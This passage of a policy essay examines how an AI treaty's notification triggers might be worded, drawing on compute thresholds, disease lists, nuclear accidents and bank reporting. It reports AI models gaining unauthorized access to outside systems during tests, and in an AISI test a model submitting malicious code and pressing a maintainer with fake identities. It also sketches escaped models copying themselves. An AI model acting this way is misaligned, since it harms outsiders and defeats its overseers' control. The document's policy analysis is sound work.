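The true value of h could lie outside this range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, puts the halving time at two months. At that rate, a threshold would be ten times too high in less than seven months. h may also not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency gains depend on the scale of training, so the measured pace may partly reflect how quickly companies have been building larger models. If companies scaled up more slowly, h could rise.

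Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months, and a threshold set at the frontier will be one-tenth of frontier compute after 17 months.

The EU should therefore raise the 10^25 threshold if it wants to watch only the few most advanced models, and lower it if it wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues say regulators still have to choose between these purposes. Their own recommendation follows from the first, since they want to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For the second purpose, the threshold is already too high, and moving it to 10^26 would make it ten times higher.

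Harm thresholds go out of date far more slowly than compute thresholds. Fifty deaths will be as serious in 2036 as they are today, and at 3% inflation a limit of $1 billion takes about 23 years to lose half its real value. An emergency trigger based on casualties would therefore need little updating, but one based on the number of processors an escaped model was using would probably need as much as a compute threshold does.

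### When the limit caught desktop computers

The United States had a similar problem with its export limits on fast computers, which were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a company needed a license to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia, or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer. In 1997, Congress added a notification trigger that required exporters to tell the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. The president could raise that figure, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days.

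By 1999, ordinary desktop computers were reaching the limits. Apple ran a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac G4, and boasted that the government had classified the computer as a weapon. The Clinton administration raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS that year, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, and to 85,000 in January 2001. The Bush administration raised it to 190,000 a year later. The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. By then, Congress had cut its own waiting period to 60 days.

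The revisions kept the number roughly current, but the unit was becoming obsolete. MTOPS measured the performance of a single machine, but buyers had learned to link many unrestricted computers into a powerful cluster. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. The government finally replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

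Training compute could become obsolete as a measure in the same way. *Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to the computing a model uses after training, although this is a growing source of ability. If officials can change the number but not the unit, they may keep updating a threshold based on the wrong measure.

American law makes this more likely. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a statute allowing an agency to update a compute figure might not allow it to consider anything other than training compute. A broader grant of power would solve that problem, but it would also let unelected officials decide more of the law's scope.

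### A list of three diseases

The history of the disease list shows the opposite failure. The health regulations that states adopted in 1951 covered six diseases. The 1969 version covered four, and after the eradication of smallpox only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. AIDS and Ebola both emerged while the regulations were in force, but governments never added either to the list.

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, began spreading in southern China in November 2002. SARS wasn't on the list, so the regulations did not require China to notify the WHO. China first reported the outbreak in February 2003, when officials already knew of about 300 cases. The disease reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people.

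The WHO began revising the International Health Regulations in 1995 (Baker and Fidler 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). States adopted the new version in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007, twelve years after the work began.

A longer list might not have produced an earlier report. Baker and Fidler note that fear of political and economic harm had discouraged governments from reporting even the listed diseases, and that the WHO could use only information that governments supplied. No one could have listed SARS by name before it existed. But because the list was closed, China had no duty to report SARS, so other governments couldn't accuse it of breaking the regulations by staying silent.

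A majority of the WHO's assembly could amend the regulations, and the change would bind every member that didn't opt out by a deadline. Governments used this power to remove smallpox from the list, so slow procedures don't explain why the list stayed so short.

The 2005 regulations require states to report even a single case of SARS, smallpox, polio or a new type of human influenza, and they add an open-ended decision instrument for judging other events. The coronavirus that emerged in Wuhan in 2019 caused a different disease from SARS, so the duty to notify depended on that instrument. An AI treaty negotiated after a model had escaped would probably list escapes, and its list could miss the next kind of emergency in the same way.

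### Who can change the number

Legal systems offer several ways to revise a figure or list. The last column shows how much too high a compute threshold would become during each delay if h is 8.4 months.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who can block a change | Time needed | Error by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment (Kyoto Protocol, 2012) | States, which each have to ratify | A large enough minority, by not ratifying | 8 years | Nearly 3,000 times |
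| Simplified annex change (chemical weapons schedules) | A council recommends, and silence counts as consent | Any state can force a vote of the full conference | 20 months for the first change | 5 times |
| Consensus control list (Wassenaar Arrangement) | 42 states, normally once a year | Any one of them | A year or more | At least 2.7 times |
| Delegated act (AI Act, Article 51) | The European Commission | The European Parliament or the member states | 3 to 6 months for objections, plus drafting | At least 1.3 times |
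| Annual recommendation (SB 53) | California's legislature, advised by a state agency | The legislature, by doing nothing, or the governor | About a year | 2.7 times |
| Annual indexing | A formula | Nobody, unless lawmakers repeal it | Automatic | Up to 2.7 times between updates |

The Kyoto amendment set emission targets for 2013 to 2020. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

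The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a quicker procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules. Member states proposed additions in October 2018 and agreed on them in November 2019. The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first change to the schedules in the convention's history. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

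Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control, though each country applies the list through its own laws. Russia is a member, and consensus has been hard to reach since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some other members have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement. Members of an AI treaty that included rival powers could also find it hard to reach consensus.

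The EU's dispute has already lasted at least 16 months, even though the delegated act looks like a fast procedure. The Commission "shall" amend the figure "when necessary", according to the text published at ai-act-law.eu, so the Commission decides when it must act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the act contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

Europe's threshold and the WHO's list both went uncorrected even though the procedures for changing them were fairly quick. In each case the old text stayed in force if nobody acted, and this default probably matters more than the speed of the procedure. The American reporting thresholds fit this pattern, since the one for mergers updates automatically and the one for cash doesn't.

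Drafters could reverse the default by making a number expire on a fixed date unless states renew it, with an open standard then taking its place. This would put pressure on governments that value the number to renew it, but a government that preferred the open standard could get it by blocking renewal.

### Formulas and moving targets

Indexing a compute threshold requires a formula with a value for the halving time, h. Suppose a treaty lowers its threshold on the assumption that h is 8.4 months. After three years the threshold will be about 20 times lower. If h was actually 14.3 months, the threshold will be more than three times too low, and if h was 4.5 months, it will be 13 times too high. Leaving the threshold unchanged would be worse, making it about 6 times too high in the first case and 256 times too high in the second.

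Erben and colleagues suggest a relative threshold as another option, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's data, the largest run before February 2025 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would then have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 on the day of its release, and models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have dropped out even though they hadn't changed. A relative threshold keeps the list of covered models short, but dropping off the list doesn't show that a model has become safe. Erben and colleagues also suggest using a trend instead of the single largest run, which would smooth out the jumps.

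An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined the models it covered by ability instead. It applied to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a clause stays up to date because it is closer to a standard, and it requires somebody to judge each model's performance.

Whoever revises a threshold also needs data on cases below it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. A technical body could use data from the monitored runs to track improvements in efficiency and adjust both thresholds. The body would first need an agreed starting point, and the proposals differ widely. Among those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026),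 the limit above which training would be illegal ranges from 10^24 to 10^27.

### Who experts think should decide

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 of them answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

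| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academia and civil society | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants also agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process, which may explain the low score for companies. They agreed almost as strongly (1.47) that thresholds should be "future-proof". The survey used this term to mean frequently updated, but Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that people could also read it as not needing updates. Those readings would lead to nearly opposite drafting advice, so the score is poor evidence for frequent revision.

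The survey covered thresholds for managing risky AI systems, not treaties or emergency notification. It shows whom these experts would trust, but not whether a broad panel could agree on a new number in time. A panel that only advises would also leave the default in place, as SB 53 does by having an agency make recommendations to the legislature.

### Whether revision defeats the purpose of a rule

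If officials keep changing the number, a developer can't be sure which limit will apply when it finishes training a model, and a duty officer may be working from an old manual. On this view, constant revision takes away a rule's main benefit, predictability, and leaves its drawbacks in place.

Kaplow replies that a standard doesn't avoid the problem. When circumstances change, the correct application of "significant harm" changes too, and everyone who applies the phrase has to work out the new answer separately, whereas somebody revising a rule can work it out once and publish it. A rule a few months out of date may still be easier to predict than a standard that nobody has interpreted recently.

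Revising a rule can be worth the effort, judging by the figures used earlier to compare rules with standards. Suppose the rule is revised twice a year, and each revision takes the full 100 units of effort to write, plus 1 unit for each of 100 governments to update its manuals. Revision then takes 400 units a year. If each use of the rule saves 9 units, 45 uses a year are enough to justify that effort. Even if most cases are easy and each use saves only 1 unit, 400 uses are enough, and officials made 1,000 assessments in the hypothetical year.

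Predictability matters less for an emergency trigger than for a coverage threshold. Developers can reasonably complain if a coverage threshold changes halfway through a training run, but after an accident officials mostly need to know which figure is in force that day. Fixed revision dates and a single official copy would meet much of that need.

Revising a compute threshold continuously would also achieve little. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year. If the appropriate threshold halves every 8.4 months, the one in force would be too high by a factor of about 1.6 by the next review. That is smaller than the error in Epoch AI's estimates when it has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, which is typically a factor of 2.2.

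## How open wording permits silence

A phrase like "significant harm" contains no number to update, which spares drafters most of the work of keeping a rule current. The usual objection is that it lets a reluctant government say nothing. The wording leaves the notifier to decide whether an event qualifies. Notifying has drawbacks for the notifier, while much of the benefit of a warning goes to other countries, and outsiders can't easily check whether the notifier decided honestly. So if an event is near the threshold, the notifier will tend to stay silent.

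Some arithmetic helps to show how much of this depends on wording. Let N be what it costs a government to notify, after subtracting any benefit such as foreign help. If the government stays silent, others may learn of the event anyway (with probability d). They may then conclude that the treaty required a notification (probability q) and make the government pay a cost F, such as lost trust or trade. A government that considers only its own costs stays silent when:

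N > d × q × F

The trigger's wording mainly affects q. As an invented example, suppose that N is 10, F is 40, and there is a 50% chance that others find out. If a clear rule covers the event, others will almost certainly call silence a breach, so let q be 0.9. The expected loss from silence is then 18, which is more than N, so the government notifies. Under an open phrase, officials can defend a narrower reading, so let q be 0.3. The expected loss falls to 6, and the government stays silent. But if there is only a 10% chance that others find out, the expected loss is 3.6 even under the clear rule, so the government stays silent and better wording would not change that.

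Nuclear accidents are a good test of the argument because the treaty that covers them has an open trigger and outsiders can detect radiation from far away.

### Chernobyl and the treaty that followed

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April 1986. On Monday, a worker at a nuclear plant in Sweden walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm. The Swedes checked their own plant, then found that monitoring stations across the country were registering high radiation levels (Malone, *The Chernobyl Accident*). The Soviet government made its first brief announcement that evening.

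When the Chernobyl accident happened, Soviet officials had no notification clause to interpret. (They arguably had a general duty to warn, since in 1949 the International Court of Justice had held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about a minefield in its waters.) Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that governments hide accidents, but it can't show that vague wording makes them do so.

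Chernobyl complicates the idea that governments stay silent because the harm falls abroad. Much of the worst harm fell on Soviet citizens, 28 of whom had died by the end of July 1986. But a prompt warning to other governments would mainly have helped foreigners, such as the Polish mothers whom Malone describes fighting over iodine for their children.

Publicity was expensive. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, the European Parliament called for compensation, and Oregon announced that it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for radiation tests. But a government can avoid these costs through silence only if the accident stays secret, and this accident could not be kept secret.

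Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists 136 parties, including Russia.

Part of the convention's trigger is close to a rule, because Article 1 lists the facilities and activities covered, from reactors to radioactive power sources in space. But an accident must also have caused, or be able to cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". If so, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected.

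The convention doesn't define "radiological safety significance". The phrase could mean any measurable rise in radiation, a dose above the legal limit for the public, or a level at which a government would tell people to stay indoors. The doses involved can differ by a factor of thousands. The text also leaves open whose safety limits count if the two countries have different ones. (How likely the harm has to be, given the words "could be", is a separate problem.)

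Other articles make silence easier. States "may" notify each other of lesser accidents but don't have to. Only a state that has already supplied information must respond to requests for more, and only as far as is reasonably practicable. If two states disagree about what the convention requires, they may have to consult for a year before either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Any state can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

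The open wording mainly gives governments room to stay silent about smaller accidents. It would hardly matter in a second Chernobyl, because no government could seriously deny that such an accident was significant.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told an informal network of European scientists that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air in Milan. Reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues later compiled more than 1,100 air measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. The highest in Europe was a harmless 176 millibecquerels per cubic meter, at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September. The network's laboratories can detect less than a ten-thousandth of that.

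Masson and colleagues estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106, nearly 500 times as much as escaped in a 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, a Siberian reprocessing plant.

On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 countries for data and possible sources. None declared an accident or knew of a source. Two days later, regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a release there. Yet weather-based simulations pointed to an area between the Volga and the Urals. That area includes Mayak, a large complex that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel and belongs to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

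On 20 November, Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, said it had measured "extremely high" contamination in the southern Urals in late September. The level at Argayash, near Mayak, was 986 times the previous month's, according to DW's *Radioactivity source narrowed down*. The next day, the agency denied that any level had qualified as "extremely high". It also suggested that environmental groups were interested in the data because they were drawing up next year's budgets. The Watchers' *Extremely high concentrations of radioactive Ru-106 in Urals confirmed and denied* (2017) describes both statements.

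Chemistry World reported that Roshydromet also said the levels were 100 to 10,000 times below the permitted maximum. Both figures can be correct because the air normally contains almost no ruthenium-106, so 986 times the normal level can still be a small amount.

Russian bodies gave several reasons to think that Mayak was not responsible:

- Readings were higher in Romania, as Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* points out. But Romanian stations took short samples, while many others ran for a week and diluted the cloud with clean air. Once Masson and colleagues corrected for this, Romania no longer stood out.
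- Mayak said it had not extracted ruthenium-106 from spent fuel "for many years", according to The Financial Express' *Russia admits radiation spike in Ural Mountains*. But ruthenium can escape as an unwanted gas during reprocessing, so a plant could release it without trying to extract it.
- Russia's nuclear regulator inspected Mayak from 26 October to 3 November and found levels within the permitted limits, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Amid Radiation Scare, Russian Atomic Agency Finds No Violations* (2017). By then a month had passed. The cloud took no more than three days to pass any Romanian station, so clean air in late October reveals little about September.
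- Officials suggested that a satellite's radioactive battery had burned up in the atmosphere. But Masson and colleagues found less ruthenium on mountaintops than in nearby lowlands, the opposite of what a satellite would leave, and space organizations had no satellite missing.

A Russian research institute set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018. The commission agreed that the release was about 100 terabecquerels but did not agree on its source. European regulators asked about taking measurements on site, but their request "did not receive a positive answer", according to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by the regulators' group ENSREG.

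Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, analyzed an air filter from Vienna. Its mix of ruthenium isotopes matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses this fuel.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone released a large amount of ruthenium-106 in late September 2017 | Established |
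| Levels outside Russia were harmless | Established |
| The release came from the southern Urals | Very likely, from weather simulations and measurements |
| It came from Mayak | Likely but unproven; Mayak denies it |
| The plant was preparing material for an Italian physics experiment | Plausible, because the fuel was unusually fresh, but circumstantial |
| Officials knew of an accident and stayed silent because Article 1 was vague | No direct evidence |

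Rosatom denied that an accident had happened at any of its sites, rather than arguing that one had been too small to require notification. A precise trigger, such as any release above 1 terabecquerel, would not have prevented that denial, so the case is weak evidence that open wording caused the silence.

It is better evidence that open wording protects a silent government afterward. If someone proved tomorrow that Mayak was the source, Russia could still argue that it had owed no notification, because no other country was in danger. With a threshold of 1 terabecquerel, a release of 100 or 250 would be an obvious breach. (Critics could reply that nobody knew at the time of the release where the wind would take it, and that Kazakhstan is only about 200 kilometers from Mayak.)

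The case also shows that outsiders can detect an event without being able to establish who caused it. Scientists found the ruthenium within about a week, but nine years later no government has accepted responsibility.

### How much harm is "significant"

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has tried to explain what "significant" harm means. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) would require states to notify each other without delay of emergencies involving activities that risk "significant transboundary harm". The articles never became a treaty, but they are a natural starting point for interpreting the phrase.

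According to the commentary, significant harm is more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect in another country, for example on health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment, and that effect must be objectively measurable.

This means a government can't wait for a catastrophe before reporting, but it doesn't have to report a harmless trace. The ruthenium was plainly detectable, but it probably didn't cause significant harm outside Russia. *Fate and health implications of the radioactive ultrafine aerosols in the air* puts the dose from breathing it at around 1 microsievert, a thousandth of the usual annual limit for the public.

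The gloss is less helpful between these extremes. The Commission concedes that the word is ambiguous, that applying it involves a value judgment, and that the answer can change as people learn more or come to care about different things. Radiation experts can draw on decades of research on dose and illness, but nobody has an equivalent for an escaped AI model. If such a model rents computers in another country and pays for them, it is hard to say whether anyone there has suffered a "real detrimental effect" yet.

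The draft articles also cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences", a limit the Commission added to exclude matters such as monetary policy. A market panic set off by AI trading systems would probably not count. An AI treaty could borrow the Commission's definition of "significant" but would have to drop this limit.

The articles allow states to withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets. The commentary applies this exception to several duties to share information but doesn't mention the duty to notify others of an emergency. A government could therefore argue for withholding details of how an accident happened, but would have a weaker case for hiding the accident itself. An AI treaty could make the same distinction, allowing a government to warn others about an escaped model without explaining how it escaped.

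### Governments that break clear duties

Governments also stay silent when the wording requires them to report, as some did about listed diseases under the old health regulations. The list made their duty obvious, but they could hope that nobody would find out or that little would happen if somebody did. Officials may also stay silent in good faith because they fail to recognize a notifiable event.

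Incentives probably matter more than wording. This weakens the argument from discretion but doesn't refute it, since vague words need only make silence easier for the argument to hold. How much easier is unknown, and finding out would require comparing similar accidents under clear and vague triggers, including accidents that governments successfully hid.

### Banks that report too much

Vague duties can also produce too many reports. US banks must file a suspicious activity report on many transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" a link to crime. This wording is about as open as the nuclear trigger, yet banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, by FinCEN's count.

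The volume of reports alone doesn't show that banks file too many, because there may be a great deal of crime to report. But banks have good reason to file too many, since regulators can fine them heavily for missing a suspicious transaction, whereas a needless report takes only some staff time.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. If the fines for missing money laundering are too high, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions they find less suspicious. The reports then carry less information, because investigators can no longer tell which ones the bank was worried about.

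In a simplified model, a bank reports a transaction if the chance that it is criminal, multiplied by the expected fine for missing it, exceeds the cost of a report. If a report costs $50 and the expected fine is $5,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the expected fine is $500,000, the cutoff falls to 0.01%. If the bank reports everything, its reports are no more useful to investigators than a list of all its transactions.

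Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure can also improve reporting. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. A rise in reports is therefore not always defensive filing. This is compatible with Takáts's warning, which is about excessive fines.

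### An accident at a leading AI company

Open wording can lead to silence or to needless alerts, depending on who bears the consequences of each mistake. The formula from the start of this section can produce either result. In the table, notifying still carries a loss of 10, and others still have an even chance of finding out. Each cell gives the average loss from silence, and the notifier reports if it exceeds 10.

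| Event and wording | Chance that others see a breach (q) | Low penalty (F = 40) | High penalty (F = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event, clear rule | 0.9 | 18: notifies | 450: notifies |
| Serious event, open phrase | 0.3 | 6: stays silent | 150: notifies |
| Minor event, clear rule | 0 | 0: stays silent | 0: stays silent |
| Minor event, open phrase | 0.05 | 1: stays silent | 25: notifies |

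Under the open phrase, a notifier facing a low penalty stays silent about the serious event, and one facing a high penalty reports the minor event as well as the serious one. The clear rule avoids both mistakes only under the table's assumption that the rule classifies every event correctly, and real rules misclassify some events.

Suppose the escaped model belongs to one of a country's leading AI companies. Notifying other countries could hurt the company's share price, lead them to ban its products, and show rivals where its security is weak. If the government stays silent, it would usually face little penalty, since no court is likely to punish it. A phrase like "significant transboundary harm" would also let officials plausibly claim that the incident didn't require notification.

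The chance of discovery would depend on what the model did. If it broke into foreign companies, they might notice, as Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems before OpenAI said the agents were its own. If its copies stayed on computers inside the country, foreign laboratories would have nothing like the ruthenium cloud to measure.

The company might report too much while its government reports too little. If the national regulator imposed heavy fines for missed reports, the company might report every odd result, as banks do with odd transactions. A ministry could then receive 200 reports a year and pass on two. Those 200 reports would at least create a record that an employee might leak or a legislature might demand, which would make it riskier for the ministry to stay silent.

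Governments are unlikely to agree to penalties as large as those in the high-penalty column. It may be easier to make notifying less damaging to them, for example by keeping a first notice confidential and agreeing that it admits no fault. If this cut the loss from notifying from 10 to 5, the government in the table would report the serious event even under the open phrase, because its loss from silence would still be 6.

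## What "may constitute" demands under uncertainty

Even a government with nothing to hide has to decide how sure it must be before it warns others. Six hours after the escaped model copied itself, officials might have only an unusual bill from a cloud company and a developer's suspicion that the model has escaped. The wording of the trigger determines whether that evidence is enough to require notification.

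### Five phrases, from strict to loose

| Phrase | Where it appears | What the notifier has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| "has caused" | NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The harm has already happened |
| "is likely to" | The 1986 nuclear convention, on releases of radioactive material | The release will probably happen |
| "reasonable likelihood" | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | There is a fair chance that the AI system caused the incident |
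| "capable of causing" | NIS2 | The event could do harm, whether or not it probably will |
| "may constitute" | The International Health Regulations | The event might turn out to be an emergency |

NIS2 (European Union, 2022) makes "has caused" and "is capable of causing" alternatives, so an incident can be reportable without meeting the stricter phrase. California's SB 53 does rely on a strict test like "has caused" for stolen weights, making the theft reportable only after an injury or death.

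The order is approximate because none of these texts assigns a probability to its phrase. Lawyers often take "likely" to mean more than 50%, but not always. "Capable" describes what an event could do, not how probable it is. A full reservoir is always capable of flooding the town below, so a literal reader might find "capable of causing" even looser than "may constitute".

A clause that contains the word "likely" can still be very cautious, because uncertain phrases can combine. Under the IAEA convention, a release must have occurred or be "likely to occur", it must have crossed a border or be one that "may" do so, and it must be one that "could be" significant for another state. If an official reads "likely" as 50%, and "may" and "could" as 10% each, an accident that only just passes all three tests has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5% chance of being significant for another state.

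The health regulations combine phrases in a similar way. A state must notify WHO of an event that "may constitute" an international emergency. WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* defines such an emergency partly as an event that "may require" a coordinated response.

### Three things the notifier may not know

Officials can be unsure whether an event happened at all, whether an AI system caused it, and how bad it will become.

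Doubt about whether anything happened can last for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

In other cases the event is clear but AI's role is uncertain. Gomez and colleagues examined ten cases, including an alleged poison plot in India. They discarded that case under their criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology.

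The probability of a real AI emergency, p, is the product of three probabilities. Suppose officials are 80% sure that the model has escaped. If it has, they are 90% sure that the model copied itself, rather than a human intruder copying it. If both are true, they see a 5% chance of serious harm in other countries. Then p = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 3.6%.

A trigger can allow uncertainty on one of these questions and require certainty on another. Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" that AI was the cause, but the harm must already have happened. NIS2 allows uncertainty about how bad an incident will become, but an incident must have occurred. The health regulations go furthest, because WHO counts an occurrence that "creates a potential for disease" as an event. Drafters who want early warnings have to check all three questions, since one strict condition is enough to delay a report.

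### When a doubtful event is worth reporting

Let C be the cost of a needless notice, and L the loss that a timely notice avoids if the emergency is real. Assume for simplicity that a notice costs C in either case. Notifying is then worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C / L

L is only the part of the harm that a warning can prevent. If other countries could do nothing with the information, L would be zero and there would be no point in telling them.

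As an invented example, suppose C is 1 and L is 200 for the world as a whole. States should then notify any event with more than a 0.5% chance of being a real emergency. For the notifier alone, which bears most of the burden and gets little of the benefit, C might be 10 and L only 20, so it would prefer to notify only above 50%. (If C applied only to needless notices, the thresholds would be C / (C + L), or about 0.5% and 33%.) The escaped model's 3.6% chance is about seven times the world's threshold but far below the notifier's.

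If "is likely to" means more than 50%, it requires this government to send only the notices it would have sent anyway. "May constitute" is meant to cover events between 0.5% and 50%, which other countries would want to hear about but the notifier would prefer not to report. The phrase doesn't directly change C or L, but it means a government can no longer excuse its silence by saying it wasn't sure.

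The choice of phrase also determines who bears the burden when it is unclear whether there is an emergency. Under "has caused", people in other countries bear it, because they get no warning until officials are sure. "May constitute" shifts it to the notifier, who has to report unless they can more or less rule out an emergency. This seems better, since the notifier can read the logs and question the developer, while other governments may not know there is anything to ask about.

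Officials can almost never rule out an emergency, so a literal reading of "may" would cover every chatbot outage. WHO limits this with four questions: is the event's impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread internationally, and might other countries restrict travel or trade? A state must notify if at least two of the answers are yes. Duty officers therefore don't have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, which few people could do.

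In practice, officials who hesitate usually want to wait for more information. Suppose that one more day would settle whether the emergency is real, but would waste a share s of the benefit of a warning. Notifying now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false, and C + sL if it is real, so officials should notify now when:

p > C / (C + sL)

With the world's figures, if a day's delay would lose 25% of the benefit (s = 25%), the line is 1/51, or about 2%. Notice of an event with a 1% chance of being an emergency can therefore wait a day, but notice of the escaped model can't. If a day's delay would lose the whole benefit, the line falls back to about 0.5%.

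### Stolen weights and invisible harm

Suppose a developer sees a large amount of data leaving the servers that store a model's weights. It estimates a 70% chance that this is theft, a 50% chance that a thief would get the model running, and, if so, a 5% chance of serious harm that a warning could have prevented. That makes p about 1.75%, which is above the world's basic line of 0.5% but just below the 2% line for waiting a day.

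The argument for waiting doesn't hold here, because another day would probably not settle the matter. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer can observe a theft of weights but not the harm that follows, which occurs outside its systems. Whoever suffers the harm may never learn of the theft. If waiting brings no useful information, the basic line applies and the event is worth reporting.

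Because people usually steal the weights, the question about causation also changes, to whether the model would let the thieves do something they couldn't already do. If it is no better than models anyone can download, even a confirmed theft may not be worth an international notice.

Of the five phrases, only "capable of causing" and "may constitute" would clearly cover a theft that has not yet led to harm. Gomez and colleagues go further and would escalate every theft of weights immediately, whether or not harm has followed. They justify such triggers when there is little time to intervene, no single actor can see both the danger and the harm, and severe, irreversible harm is highly probable unless someone acts. Requiring a high probability seems too strict, because even a 1% or 2% chance of a very large loss is reason enough to send a warning that could avoid it.

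### A test that reached real people

A July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how much the choice of phrase matters. AISI was testing whether models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

Models acted against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One involved an OpenAI model. The other nine were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed the behavior on 28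 July, three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no resulting harm, though AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

Suppose an AI treaty had bound the UK at the time. The table shows what each phrase would have required.

| The state must notify an AI event that... | Would the UK have had to notify? | Reason |
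|---|---|---|
| has caused serious harm abroad | No | The maintainer refused the code |
| is likely to cause serious harm abroad | Probably not | AISI stopped the runs soon after discovering the problem |
| has, with reasonable likelihood, led to serious harm abroad | No | AI was clearly the cause, but there was no serious harm |
| is capable of causing serious harm abroad | Arguably | Malicious code in public software can reach its users, but officials could say that a stopped test is no longer capable of anything |
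| may constitute an international emergency | Probably on 28 July, probably not a few days later | At first, staff didn't know what had happened in the other runs |

The answer in the last row depends on when somebody asks. To use invented figures, staff who had just found the malicious code might have put the chance of an international emergency at 2%, then lowered it to 0.1% after reviewing all the runs. The WHO timetable gives a state 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify, so the UK would have had until 31 July. By then, officials might already have concluded that there was nothing to notify. The delay would do little damage after a contained test but could be disastrous if a model were still loose. Drafters could prevent the delay by requiring a short first notice as soon as officials have grounds for concern, even if they expect to dismiss the event later.

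AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties. It published its report on 4 August. In October, AISI (2026) still called the episode "a serious incident" although no harm had resulted. AISI's disclosure is only weak evidence of how governments would behave, because AISI exists to uncover such AI behavior and has less reason to hide it than a ministry protecting a national company would.

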